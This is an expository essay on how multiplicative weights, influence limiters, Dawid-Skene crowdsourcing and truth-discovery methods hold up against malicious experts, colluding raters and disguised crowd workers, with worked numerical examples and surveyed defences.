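The best-known formula of this kind is the multiplicative weights algorithm. Researchers in several fields have used the idea, and *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) treats many of the resulting algorithms as versions of a single one. The decision-maker chooses a factor ε between 0 and 1. After each decision she learns the truth, multiplies each wrong source's weight by ε, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

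Suppose an app store consults the bought account and the analyst from the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time. Each starts with a weight of 1/2, and ε is 1/2. If the account is wrong about the first app and the analyst is right, their weights become 1/4 and 1/2, or 1/3 and 2/3 after rescaling. Two more rounds like this reduce the account's weight to 1/5 and then 1/9. When both are right or both are wrong, their rescaled weights don't change. The weights therefore depend only on the difference in their numbers of errors, and an account with k more errors than the analyst has a weight of 1/(1 + 2ᵏ).

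For each app, the store picks one of the two at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and follows its report. The chance of a wrong decision is then the total weight of the sources that are wrong. (Many papers have the decision-maker average the reports instead and measure how far the average is from the truth, which gives the same number.)

### An opponent who watches his weight

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, study this situation with one honest source and one malicious one. The honest source is right with probability μ each time, whatever has happened before. The malicious source knows the truth, the value of μ and the current weights, and wants as many wrong decisions as possible. It doesn't know whether the honest source is about to make a mistake. If w is the malicious source's weight,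 four things can happen:

| Account's report | Analyst's report | Chance of a wrong decision | Account's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Right | w | falls |
| False | Wrong | 1 | unchanged |
| True | Right | 0 | unchanged |
| True | Wrong | 1 − w | rises |

With μ = 0.7, a lie leads to a wrong decision with probability 0.3 + 0.7w, while a true report leads to one with probability 0.3(1 − w). A lie always does more immediate damage, but it also risks lowering the account's weight.

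The simplest attack is to lie every time. The account's weight then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on as the analyst contradicts it. These weights add up to about 1.26, so constant lying causes only about that many more wrong decisions than following the analyst alone, however many apps the store handles.

Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, prove that no plan fixed in advance does much better. As the number of decisions grows, the average loss under the best such plan approaches 1 − μ, here 0.30. The store would lose the same amount by following the analyst alone, so for fixed plans the result is more reassuring than they suggest. They take it as a sign that the algorithm is not very robust, since even a naive liar can do almost as much harm as a clever planner.

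A malicious source does better if it reacts to its weight. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that the average loss it causes stays strictly above 1 − μ in the long run and can't exceed 1 − μ² in the limit. In the strategy behind the first result, the source moves between two weights. It lies at the higher weight, and once a lie has lowered its weight, it tells the truth until a mistake by the honest source restores it.

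### Equal accuracy, badly timed errors

With μ = 0.7 and ε = 1/2, the account lies whenever its weight is 1/2 and tells the truth whenever its weight is 1/3. The figures below are calculated from Bayraktar and colleagues' model, not taken from an example in their paper.

When the account's weight is 1/2, it lies, and the decision is wrong with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.65. If the analyst is right, which has probability 0.7, the account's weight drops to 1/3. At that weight the account tells the truth, and the decision is wrong with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.20. If the analyst is then wrong, which has probability 0.3, the account's weight returns to 1/2.

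Let s be the long-run share of apps for which the account's weight is 1/2. In the long run, it must leave that weight as often as it comes back:

0.7s = 0.3(1 − s), so s = 0.3.

The average loss is therefore

0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.335.

The account lies about 30% of the apps, so its accuracy is 70%, exactly the same as the analyst's. If it had lied about a random 30%, the store would have lost 0.30 however it divided the weights, because both sources would have been right 70% of the time. But the account lies only when its weight is 0.5, which is 0.117 above its average weight of 0.383. Multiplying that difference by the 0.3 of apps it lies about gives the extra loss of 0.035. The store could not detect this problem from the two accuracies, even if it estimated them perfectly.

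The account can't improve on this in the long run. Compared with the store following the analyst alone, the account gains its current weight w when it lies and the analyst contradicts it, and loses w when it tells the truth and the analyst is wrong. The first event moves its weight one step down, and the second moves it one step up. If the weight goes down more often than up, it vanishes, and if it goes up more often, the account is mostly helping the store. To keep gaining, the account must therefore balance the two. Each step down from 1/2 to 1/3 then has a matching step up from 1/3 to 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and no other pair of neighbouring weights gives a larger gain. The steps balance only if the account lies 30% of the time, which allows 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 steps down per app, so the account gains at most 0.21/6 = 0.035 per app.

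This also explains why an opponent gains so little from a plan fixed in advance. He could decide to lie about three apps in ten, but he can't know when the analyst's mistakes will have raised the account's weight. The difference in errors then drifts at random, and the account's weight is close to 0 or 1 most of the time. Neighbouring weights there are almost equal, so he would gain almost nothing by timing his lies.

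### Harsh and mild penalties

The store can reduce the gain from timing by choosing a milder factor, which brings neighbouring weights closer together. But the store then takes longer to shut out an account that always lies. The same calculation gives the following results for other values of ε, with μ = 0.7 and equal starting weights.

| Factor after an error | Extra wrong decisions if the account always lies, in total | Average loss if the account times its lies |
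|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 0.306 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.335 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.386 |
| close to 0 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

A factor close to 0 amounts to following whichever source has made fewer errors and tossing a coin when they are level. If the store favoured the account at ties instead, the account could lie whenever they were level and tell the truth whenever it was one error behind. The store would then be wrong about every app on which they were level and about 30% of the others:

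0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

This equals 1 − μ², the upper limit that Bayraktar and colleagues prove. With two sources that are each right 70% of the time, the store would do worse than by tossing a coin. But with equal starting weights and ties broken at random, the account never gets above 0.405, so the general limit is far above the worst case for this store.

An attacker can also calculate his best plan exactly for any number of decisions. Etesami and colleagues point out that the order of past errors doesn't affect the weight, so the number of possible weights grows only in proportion to the number of decisions. Working backwards from the last decision then takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of decisions. In their simulations, an attacker who reacted did better than one who followed a fixed plan, and his advantage grew with the number of decisions.

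Another test set four honest sources against one attacker. When each honest source was right half the time, the results were close to those with a single honest source holding their combined weight. The results were less close when the honest sources' accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. If the attacker knows nothing about the truth and the facts may follow any pattern, his safest attack is to report at random.

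### A guarantee that assumes nothing about accuracy

Researchers in online learning, the study of sequential decisions with feedback, judge such algorithms by their regret. Regret is the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best single source in hindsight. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) studied multiplicative weights in a worst-case setting, with no assumptions about how the losses arise.

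The bound for ε = 1/2 takes only a few lines. Leave out the rescaling, so that the weights start at 1/2 each and only ever fall. If sources holding a share ℓ of the total weight are wrong about an app, the store's loss is ℓ, and the total weight shrinks by the factor 1 − ℓ/2, which is at most e^(−ℓ/2). After many apps with a combined loss of L, the total weight is therefore at most e^(−L/2). But the total can't be smaller than the analyst's own weight, which after M errors is (1/2)^(M+1). So

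(1/2)^(M+1) ≤ e^(−L/2), and therefore L ≤ 2 ln 2 × (M + 1) ≈ 1.386(M + 1).

With an analyst who is wrong 30% of the time, the store loses at most about 0.416 per app in the long run. This bound is tighter than 1 − μ² = 0.51, and it remains tighter whenever the analyst's accuracy is above 0.386. It is for ε = 1/2, however, while the looser bound holds for every ε. The true worst case is 0.335.

The derivation holds however the account chooses its reports, even if it is careless, malicious or aware of every weight, and the store doesn't need to estimate the account's accuracy. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on the same property and stresses that the guarantee holds for any set of experts, including those that adapt as the game goes on.

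A crowd of opponents changes little either. With N sources and any ε, the bound becomes

L ≤ (M ln(1/ε) + ln N)/(1 − ε).

If the analyst faced 999 malicious accounts instead of one, the store could make about 12 more wrong decisions in total, but its long-run error rate per app would not rise. Under a simple majority vote, the same accounts would decide every outcome. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) combines the answers of several language models using credibility scores updated from their past contributions. It reports that this limits the damage even when most of the models are adversarial.

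### Making the penalties milder over time

With a fixed factor, the account's extra 0.035 per app never goes away. The remedy is to punish errors harshly at first and more mildly as the record grows. The usual measure of harshness is the learning rate η = ln(1/ε). Bayraktar and colleagues let it fall with the number t of decisions,

ηₜ = √(8 ln 2 / t),

and cite a theorem under which the excess over the better source, after n decisions, is at most about 1.18√n + 0.29. Over 10,000 apps, this is 118 extra wrong decisions, or 0.012 per app. Since √n/n shrinks to zero, the average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as with the analyst alone. For short records the guarantee is weak. It drops below the 0.035 that the account can gain against ε = 1/2 only after about 1,150 apps.

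How the store applies the falling rate makes a large difference. The theorem, from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, is for a decision-maker who applies the current rate to each source's entire record, so old and recent errors count the same. The update formula in Bayraktar and colleagues' paper instead multiplies the latest weights by a factor for the latest error only, so early errors keep the heavier penalties from when the rate was higher.

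A patient attacker could exploit that. Suppose the account tells the truth about the first 4,900 of 10,000 apps and lies about the remaining 5,100. Under the printed formula, the analyst's early errors count so heavily against the analyst that the account keeps nearly all the weight until almost the end, and the store is wrong about roughly half of the apps.

Under the version in the theorem, after 4,900 true reports the account has made about 1,470 fewer errors than the analyst. It uses up that lead in about 2,100 lies, since the analyst contradicts 70% of them. By then the store has been wrong about 2,100 of 7,000 apps, or 30%, which is no worse than with the analyst alone. The account therefore gains nothing from camouflage in the long run, because its true reports help the store as much as its later lies hurt it.

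### Where the guarantee runs out

The store has to learn which reports were wrong. If it blocks an app, it may never find out whether the app was malware. Someone might also falsify the feedback. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) assumes that the sources' true losses come from a fixed distribution, but that an adversary can alter the feedback by a total of up to C, an amount the decision-maker doesn't know. With a falling learning rate, the extra loss grows only in proportion to C, plus a term that depends on the number of sources and by how much the best one outperforms the rest.

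Many systems get no feedback on whether reports were accurate, so they judge each source by its agreement with the others. In *IPEK* (2026), a trust system for networks of vehicles that warn each other about road events, a reporter who strays far enough from the consensus loses half of its remaining credibility each time. An honest reporter with small deviations keeps at least 80%. But the rule penalises disagreement, not error, so it would lower the scores of honest reporters if liars set the consensus. The same formula can also restore credibility quickly, taking a reporter from zero to 75% after two rounds of full agreement.

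Stakes matter here as much as they did for camouflage. Suppose the account tells the truth about twenty minor apps and then lies about one that matters 25 times as much. If the store halves a source's weight after every error, the account holds about 97% of the weight by the last app. If an error on a minor app counts as a loss of 1, the store's expected loss is 25.6, compared with 13.5 if it follows only the analyst.

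If the store scales each penalty to the stake, an error about a minor app multiplies the source's weight by only 0.973, and the expected loss drops to about 19.9. That is still far above 13.5, but it is within the bound because the bound's fixed term grows in proportion to the largest stake. A guarantee about long-run averages therefore offers little protection when one decision has a larger stake than all the others combined.

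The largest possible loss must also be limited. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a decision-maker who uses a logarithmic formula to combine the probabilities her sources report. Her loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gives to the truth. In the first round, a source with at least half the weight can assign the truth a probability so small that her loss is at least half the number of rounds still to come. She can't make up that loss even by exactly following another source that is perfect from then on.

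The guarantee is also useful only if at least one source is good. If the analyst only tossed a coin, the store could match his results and still be wrong half the time. The bound is relative to the best single source, so it doesn't guarantee the extra accuracy that a weighted vote can gain by combining several sources.

A strategic source is also a poor standard of comparison because its reports depend on the rule the store uses. Regret compares the store's losses with those it would have had by following the reports a source actually made, not the reports the source would have made under another rule. In the two-weight attack, the account reports correctly on 70% of the apps, but it would have lied every time if the store had followed it alone. Low regret relative to the account is therefore not evidence of success. The comparison with the analyst is meaningful because his errors would have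 been the same under either rule.

The guarantee also doesn't cover every way of learning from experts. In *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), a learner uses data from an expert's choices to work out what kind of world it is in. Data from a mistaken expert, who chose at random among the bad options, at worst didn't help, but data from an adversarial expert, who behaved as if in a different world, could leave the learner worse off than with no expert. Multiplicative weights avoids this because it keeps adjusting each source's weight based on that source's results.

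### Limiting the damage an account can do

Regret counts both the harm from believing bad reports and the loss from ignoring good ones. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami thought preventing the harm was more urgent in a system that anyone can join under several names, since attackers have no reason to attack if they can do little damage. In 2007 they proposed the influence limiter, an addition to recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like.

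In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe a system that processes ratings in order and records how much each one changes the prediction for a particular user. When that user later rates the item, a rater gains credit if their change reduced the prediction's error and loses credit if it increased the error. The system then scales down the rater's next change so that the harm it could do never exceeds the rater's credit so far plus a small starting allowance of c/n.

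Each account can therefore do at most c/n more harm than good in total, and n accounts together at most c. Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if no attacker with up to n fake accounts can cause more than c of immediate damage in total. The limiter meets this standard under mild technical assumptions about the attack, without assuming anything about how many raters are honest. An account can still build up a reputation and then use it to lie, but by this measure it can only undo the good it has done, plus the allowance of c/n. If the system weights errors by their stakes, the same limit applies to the reviewer who has already reviewed twenty minor apps, so the harm he does on the important one can't exceed the good he did on the others by more than c/n.

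The limiter discards most of what honest newcomers know, because it can't distinguish them from fake accounts. Suppose the app store wants to limit the total damage from 100 fake accounts to 1, the equivalent of one completely wrong prediction. Each new account then starts with an allowance of 0.01 and about 1% of full influence. A genuine reviewer whose reports would reduce the error by 0.1 per app at full influence reduces it by only 0.001 at first, so his allowance compounds at about 10% per app. He reaches full influence after 49 apps, and by then the store has missed a total improvement of about 3.8.

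To guard against 10,000 fake accounts, the store would have to start him at 0.0001. He would then need 97 apps, and the missed improvement would be about 8.7. A hundredfold increase in fake accounts therefore roughly doubles the missed improvement. Resnick and Sami prove that this holds generally, and that the limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) information from each genuine rater.

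Resnick and Sami (2008) then proved, in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, that no better design can avoid this loss. Any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,024 accounts answer two-option questions by tossing coins, on average one will get the first ten right, and its record over those ten questions will be identical to that of a source that knows the answers. A system that trusted the expert sooner would have to trust the lucky guesser as well. Doubling the number of guessers lengthens the expected lucky run by one question, so the number of questions the system must wait before trusting a source grows with the logarithm of the number of guessers.

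A system that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to discard everything genuine raters contributed, which would make it useless. A store that uses the limiter therefore still needs another way to keep the number of fake accounts down, such as a fee or an identity check.

The limiter also requires the same user to give feedback on many of a rater's items. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses large communities where people rarely meet twice. Its protocol uses online learning to adjust a measure of trust between users, and tracks the favours they owe each other. Honest users do nearly as well as if they had excluded all the dishonest ones, even when coordinated manipulators are a large majority and each person has only a few interactions.

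Resnick and Sami's guarantee covers only immediate damage, the change in the prediction right after a rating. A recommender system may also use that rating to interpret later ones. An attacker who knows the system's formula could submit a harmless-looking rating that makes the system misinterpret later honest ratings, and the limiter would count the resulting error against the honest raters. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more acute in recommender systems than in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, because a rating's effect on later predictions is easier to foresee. They left the problem open.

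## Estimating the reliability of crowd workers who hide among honest ones

Multiplicative weights and the influence limiter both require someone to find out afterwards which reports were wrong. Companies that use crowdsourcing, paying many people online to do small tasks, often can't. They buy labels for thousands of items because they don't know the right answers, so they have to judge workers by comparing their answers with each other. A malicious worker can exploit this by agreeing with the honest workers on most items and lying about a few.

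### Scoring workers without knowing the answers

Suppose an app store pays several online workers to label each app "malware" or "not malware". The store could estimate the correct labels with a weighted vote if it knew how accurate each worker was, and it could calculate each worker's accuracy if it knew the correct labels, but it knows neither. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both together, which many crowdsourcing systems now use.

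The Dawid-Skene model describes worker k by two numbers: αₖ, the probability that the worker reports "malware" when the app is malware, and βₖ, the probability that the worker reports "not malware" when it is clean. The store then alternates between two steps:

1. It guesses the answers. In the first round it can use a simple majority vote. In later rounds it applies Bayes' rule to the current scores, which gives a probability ωₘ that app m is malware.
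2. It scores the workers by how well their labels fit those guesses.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, give the formulas for the scores. If xₖₘ is 1 when worker k calls app m malware and 0 otherwise, then

αₖ = Σ ωₘxₖₘ / Σ ωₘ and βₖ = Σ (1 − ωₘ)(1 − xₖₘ) / Σ (1 − ωₘ),

where the sums run over the apps that worker k labelled. The store also re-estimates the share of malware, p, as the average of all the ωₘ. When the numbers stop changing, it treats every app with ωₘ above one half as malware.

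A simplified version, with one accuracy per worker and firm guesses instead of probabilities, shows how the second round can correct the first. Five workers label the same twenty apps. Two of them each agree with the majority on 18 apps and the other three on 12, so their estimated accuracies are 0.9 and 0.6, and their log-odds weights are 2.197 and 0.405. On one app, the two stronger workers say "malware" and the three weaker ones say "not malware". The majority vote labelled this app clean, but the weights are now 4.39 to 1.22 in favour of malware, so the store changes its guess. Each stronger worker also disagreed with the majority on one other app. If each was alone in that disagreement, no other guess changes. The two stronger workers now agree with the store's guesses on 19 of the 20 apps and the others on 11, and the procedure stops.

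Truth discovery applies the same idea to numbers, such as temperatures. One method, called CRH, estimates each value as a weighted average of the workers' reports. It then sets each worker's weight to

ln(total squared distance of all workers from the estimates / this worker's squared distance),

and repeats. A worker who accounts for a tenth of the total distance gets a weight of 2.30, and one who accounts for half of it gets 0.69. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe the reasoning behind such methods: a worker who rarely strays far from the majority is probably reliable, and information from reliable workers is probably correct.

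### Two solutions that fit equally well

This reasoning is circular, and the labels alone can't show whether it has led to the right answers or to their exact opposites. Under the Dawid-Skene model, the probability of the labels that one app receives is

pA + (1 − p)B.

Here A is the probability of those labels if the app is malware. It is the product of αₖ for each worker who said "malware" and 1 − αₖ for each who didn't. B is the probability of the same labels if the app is clean, and its corresponding factors are 1 − βₖ and βₖ.

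Replacing p with 1 − p, every αₖ with 1 − βₖ, and every βₖ with 1 − αₖ swaps A with B and p with 1 − p, so the sum stays the same. Every set of labels therefore has two explanations that fit equally well. In the example with five workers, the accuracies could be 0.95 and 0.55, or 0.05 and 0.45 with every correct answer reversed.

The store needs information beyond the labels to choose between the two. Usually it assumes that most workers are right more often than wrong, as it does implicitly when it starts from a majority vote. It could also use the share of apps that are malware, if this is known and isn't one half, or a few apps whose answers it already knows.

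If the assumption about the majority is false, the method can fail completely. Suppose six of ten workers always give the wrong answer and the other four are right 90% of the time. The majority vote is wrong about every app, so the store estimates the liars' accuracy at 100% and the honest workers' at 10%, and treats each honest worker's label as evidence for the opposite label.

Kleindessner and Awasthi, in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, study a model in which almost half of the workers can be adversaries who collude perfectly and whose error rates differ from task to task. No method that uses only the labels and treats all workers alike can handle a malicious majority, because that majority could always give the opposite of the labels honest workers would have given.

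### Ninety-five right answers out of a hundred

A malicious worker can do harm even when most workers are honest and the store has measured every accuracy correctly. Suppose three honest workers are each right 70% of the time, which gives each a weight of 0.847. A malicious worker labels 95 of 100 apps correctly and lies about five he has chosen. His accuracy is 95%, so his weight is ln 19 = 2.944. The honest workers' weights total 2.54, so he outvotes them on every app, even when all three contradict him.

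The store's decisions are right on the 95 apps he reports truthfully and wrong on the other five. Without him, the majority of the three honest workers would be right 78.4% of the time, and the store would make about 22 mistakes instead of five. By its overall error rate, he is its best worker. But on the five apps he cares about, he lowers its accuracy from 78.4% to zero. He does more harm than good if a mistake about one of those five hurts the store more than about 5.2 times as much as a mistake about any other app.

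An honest worker with 95% accuracy would have the same weight and make the same number of errors. But those errors would fall on random apps, while the malicious worker can choose five apps from one developer. Unlike a source that lies only after it has built up trust, he can submit all hundred labels at once, because the store calculates his accuracy from the whole batch.

If the store has to estimate the accuracies from the labels, he looks even more reliable. In this example, the alternating procedure ends by accepting all his answers, including the five lies. His estimated accuracy rises from 95% to 100%, while the honest workers' average falls from 70% to 68% because they contradicted him.

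Adding honest workers helps, but slowly. With eleven of them and correctly measured accuracies, a lie by the malicious worker succeeds 43% of the time. If all twelve workers had equal votes and the store settled ties with a coin toss, the lie would succeed only 14% of the time.

### How much a disguised minority can change

Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* also describes workers who answer some tasks reliably to look normal and give wrong answers on the tasks they target. Miao and colleagues measured how much damage such workers could do to the Dawid-Skene model by adding simulated malicious workers to three collections of labels from real workers. The malicious workers tried to change as many of the final answers as possible while keeping their estimated accuracies high. They agreed with the honest workers on items they had little chance of overturning, which gave them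 more influence over the items that were easier to change.

In one dataset, 64 honest workers judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs showed real enjoyment, with about eight labels per photograph. When 27% of the workers were malicious, nearly half of the final answers changed. Even two malicious workers with 250 labels each, fewer than the average honest worker gave, changed over 210 answers, more than 10% of the total. Malicious workers who answered at random or always contradicted the estimated answer had little effect, because the model estimated low accuracies for them.

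The other two collections were harder to attack. In one, workers judged whether two descriptions referred to the same product, and in the other, whether a tweet about a company was positive. Attacks changed at most about 30% of the answers for the products and about 2% for the tweets. Each tweet had twenty labels, which probably helped protect it. But each pair of products had only three labels, fewer than each photograph had, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. The photographs may have been easier to attack because honest workers disagreed more about smiles.

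Miao and colleagues calculated these figures by comparing the answers after the attack with those before it, not with the truth. The figures are therefore not error rates, and some of the changes may have corrected mistakes. In the main tests, the attackers also knew every honest worker's labels. When they knew the labels for only some of the items, the attack was weaker, but it still did more damage than random or contrary answers.

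Fang and colleagues ran similar tests on truth discovery. In one dataset, 38 workers had rated the strength of emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. Four malicious workers, 10% of all workers, targeted sixty of the texts, and each of these texts received one malicious rating. Under CRH, the average squared change in the estimates was 93.69, so a typical estimate moved by about 9.7 points. To shift a plain average of eleven ratings that much, a single rating would have to be more than 100 points away from the average of the others. The malicious workers also stayed within the range of the honest ratings to avoid looking like outliers. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* reports that disguised workers can also succeed against truth discovery in crowd sensing, where participants supply measurements instead of opinions.

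### Two defences and how they were tested

Fang and colleagues propose two defences. One keeps all the workers but limits the effect of extreme values. For each item, the store sorts the workers by the value they reported, divides them into four or five groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and takes the median of these averages. Very high or low values end up in the outer groups, where they can't move the median far. The other defence excludes the workers whose removal would change the estimates most, then estimates the values again.

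Both defences reduced the damage, and excluding workers reduced it more. But Fang and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, since excluding workers assumes the store knows it is under attack and how many workers are malicious. The median also became less effective as the number of attackers grew. When 30% of the workers in a collection of temperature forecasts were malicious, the average squared change was still 14.57, or about 3.8 degrees for a typical forecast.

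The defence that excludes workers can also miss colluding workers, because it adds up the effect of removing each worker separately. If five of them report the same false value, removing any one may change little because the other four remain. The same defence may exclude an honest expert, whose reports can legitimately have a large effect on the estimates.

More importantly, the attackers in these tests had optimised their reports against CRH or the other truth-discovery method, not against the defences. Like tests on recorded attacks, these tests don't show what an attacker who knew about the medians would do.

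### Separating bad workers from malicious ones

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, try to find malicious workers before combining the labels. They assume that honest workers make random mistakes, and they treat anyone whose answers follow a different pattern as an adversary, including lazy workers who give the same answer to everything.

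Removing everyone who only ever says "not malware" would remove honest workers who happened to be given only clean apps, along with those lazy workers. Jagabathula and colleagues instead penalise workers for their part in disagreements. For each app that gets both labels, the workers who said "malware" share one penalty point equally, and those who said "not malware" share another. If eight workers disagree with two, each of the eight gets 1/8 of a point and each of the two gets 1/2. A worker's score is their average penalty over all disputed apps.

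Jagabathula and colleagues prove that, when there are no adversaries and honest workers are right more than half the time on average, more accurate workers can expect lower penalties. They also work out when the method gives lazy workers higher penalties than honest ones. If q is the share of honest workers and μ is their average accuracy, one requirement is

qμ > ½.

Honest workers must therefore make up more than a simple majority. If they are right 70% of the time, they must make up more than 71% of all workers.

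The other requirement depends on how often the lazy workers' standard answer is correct. Suppose 80% of workers are honest, honest workers are right 80% of the time, and each app gets five labels. By the formula of Jagabathula and colleagues, lazy workers can expect higher penalties than honest workers only if their standard answer is correct for less than about 60% of apps. If it is correct for 70%, lazy workers are less accurate than honest ones but can expect lower penalties, because they agree with the majority more often.

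When these conditions hold, the method identifies nearly all the lazy workers if each worker provides enough labels, a number that has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of workers. But the method may also classify honest workers with below-average accuracy as adversaries. This matters more to a store that wants to train incompetent workers and ban malicious ones than to a store that only wants to remove bad labels.

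### Colluding workers and a stricter penalty

Workers who coordinate can defeat the shared penalty. Suppose fifty honest workers, who never make mistakes, each label ten of 100 apps, so that every app gets five correct labels. Six colluding workers label all 100 apps and always give the wrong answer. Each honest worker then gets a penalty of 1/5 of a point for each app they label, while each colluding worker gets only 1/6, because six workers share the penalty instead of five. A store that removed the workers with the highest penalties per app would remove honest ones.

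Jagabathula and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version. Each side of a disagreement still receives one point, but the whole point goes to one worker on that side, and the algorithm chooses these workers to spread the points as evenly as possible. A worker's score is their total points instead of their average. In the example, each side receives 100 points, so the fifty honest workers get two points each and the six colluding workers get 16 or 17 each.

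The stricter version works because a few people can't contradict everyone else on many apps without getting a high total. It may penalize honest workers too heavily if they label very many apps. In simulations, it did better than the shared penalty when the adversaries labelled many items and worse when they labelled few.

No such method can catch every attack. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that a group of malicious workers can make themselves indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest ones. Suppose only two honest workers have labelled a certain app, and two malicious workers contradict them there but agree with them everywhere else. The store sees two labels against two, from workers with equally good records, and can only guess. The number of apps that attackers can corrupt this way depends on how the store has distributed the apps among the workers. A method of combining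 labels based on the stricter penalty keeps the number of corrupted apps within a constant factor of this unavoidable minimum, if each honest worker either always answers correctly or guesses at random.

Jagabathula and colleagues also tested their methods on five collections of real labels. Removing up to ten workers from each collection improved the accuracy of six standard ways of combining labels by 9.8% on average. In three of the collections, about 30%, 17% and 9% of the workers had given the same answer to every item. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the penalties help against careless and lazy workers, but little evidence that they help against people who adapt to them. Miao and colleagues argue that such filters would miss their disguised workers, who agree with the majority on many items, though they did not test this.

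### Should a report count for less because it is unusual?

The median defence gives a report less influence because it is far from the others on the same item. In *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) define endogenous discounting as ignoring or downgrading a report because it differs from other reports or from one's own experience. Exogenous discounting means downgrading a report because its source is unreliable. They argue that endogenous discounting is a form of confirmation bias, and prove that it is unnecessary when the sources don't collude.

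The scanner, the analyst and the user from the earlier example, with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, show the mistake. Suppose the scanner and the analyst report "malware" and the user reports "not malware". At even starting odds, the odds on malware are

4 × 7/3 × 2/3 = 6.2,

which is a probability of 86%. The user is probably wrong, so it is tempting to ignore her. But that would raise the odds to 9.3 and the probability to 90%, although the app is malware in only 86% of such cases. Her report already has little effect because of her low accuracy and the strong evidence on the other side. Ignoring it counts that evidence twice.

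Muller and colleagues prove this for a much wider range of sources, including dishonest ones. The decision-maker needs beliefs about the strategies each source might be using. If the strategies are independent, she can work out separately what each report implies about the fact and then multiply the results, as in the accuracy model. She doesn't compare a report with the others when working out what it implies, so it can't count as deviant, and multiplying the results doesn't require any further discount.

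Their simulations show what can go wrong when people discount anyway. In one, a seller's reliability falls into one of ten equally likely bands. Each adviser names the right band half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If two advisers name the same band, its probability is 90%, and each of the others has a probability of 1.1%. The discounting rule rejects any report that names a band with a probability below 5%, so it now rejects every report that contradicts the first two. If a third and a fourth adviser both name another band, the two bands should be equally likely, but the rule leaves the first at 90%.

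The first two advisers name the same wrong band with probability 1/36. When this happens, the rule rejects correct reports and accepts any that repeat the mistake, so more advice makes the estimate worse. In another simulation with 10,000 runs, people who discounted unusual reports made less profit than those who didn't, but much more than people who ignored all advice. Discounting reduced profit only slightly because the first two groups mostly made the same decisions.

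A decision-maker can still learn from disagreements about other items without contradicting the proof. A worker who is often in the minority may be unreliable, and lowering that worker's weight on every item is exogenous discounting. The Dawid-Skene model and the penalties of Jagabathula and colleagues both work this way, using each worker's record over many items. Discounting may also help a rough method that doesn't calculate probabilities correctly, but Muller and colleagues say that anyone who proposes this should show that it beats the alternatives, not merely that it beats having no filter.

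The most important exception is collusion. When sources coordinate, their reports aren't independent, so the decision-maker can't evaluate each one separately. Muller and colleagues still advise against simple discounting. A group of liars will give similar reports, so a rule that favours common reports helps them, and it helps larger groups more. They recommend looking for groups of sources that act together. They acknowledge that this argument isn't a proof, and it doesn't rule out a method such as the median, which limits what a small coalition can do. But their proof shows that, even when sources collude, a buyer shouldn't dismiss other people's warnings just because a seller has treated her well.

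The proof also takes the sources' strategies as given, so if the decision-maker changes her rule and the sources respond, she needs new beliefs about their strategies.

### Questions with known answers

The store can mix in some apps whose answers it already knows, called gold questions, to avoid judging workers by their agreement with each other. Gold questions directly measure how often a worker is right, and a few are enough to choose between the two solutions of the Dawid-Skene model. If workers give seven right answers and three wrong ones on gold questions, an accuracy of 0.7 is about 30 times as likely as one of 0.3.

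Gold questions are less effective against someone who rarely lies. Suppose the malicious worker with 95 right answers out of 100 can't tell which apps are gold questions, and his five lies are as likely to fall on those apps as on any others. If there are ten gold questions, he has a 58% chance of answering all ten correctly, compared with less than 3% for an honest worker with an accuracy of 70%. The store would need 37 gold questions for a 90% chance of catching him in at least one lie, and even then one wrong answer wouldn't distinguish him from an honest worker who makes mistakes. Jagabathula and colleagues note that finding enough items with known answers can be difficult and expensive.

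Workers may also recognise the gold questions. If the store puts them all at the start, a worker can answer the first few tasks carefully and the rest at random, a pattern that Jagabathula and colleagues mention. Gold questions may stand out because the store has chosen unusually clear cases to prevent disputes over the answers.

Colluding workers can also identify gold questions by their repetition. Suppose each worker gets 20 apps, 2 from a pool of 10 gold questions and 18 from 10,000 ordinary apps. If two workers compare their lists and find an app on both, the probability that it is a gold question is over 90%. With a pool of 1,000 gold questions, that probability drops to about 11%, barely above the 10% for any app on a worker's list. But the store would then have to find out the truth about 1,000 apps.

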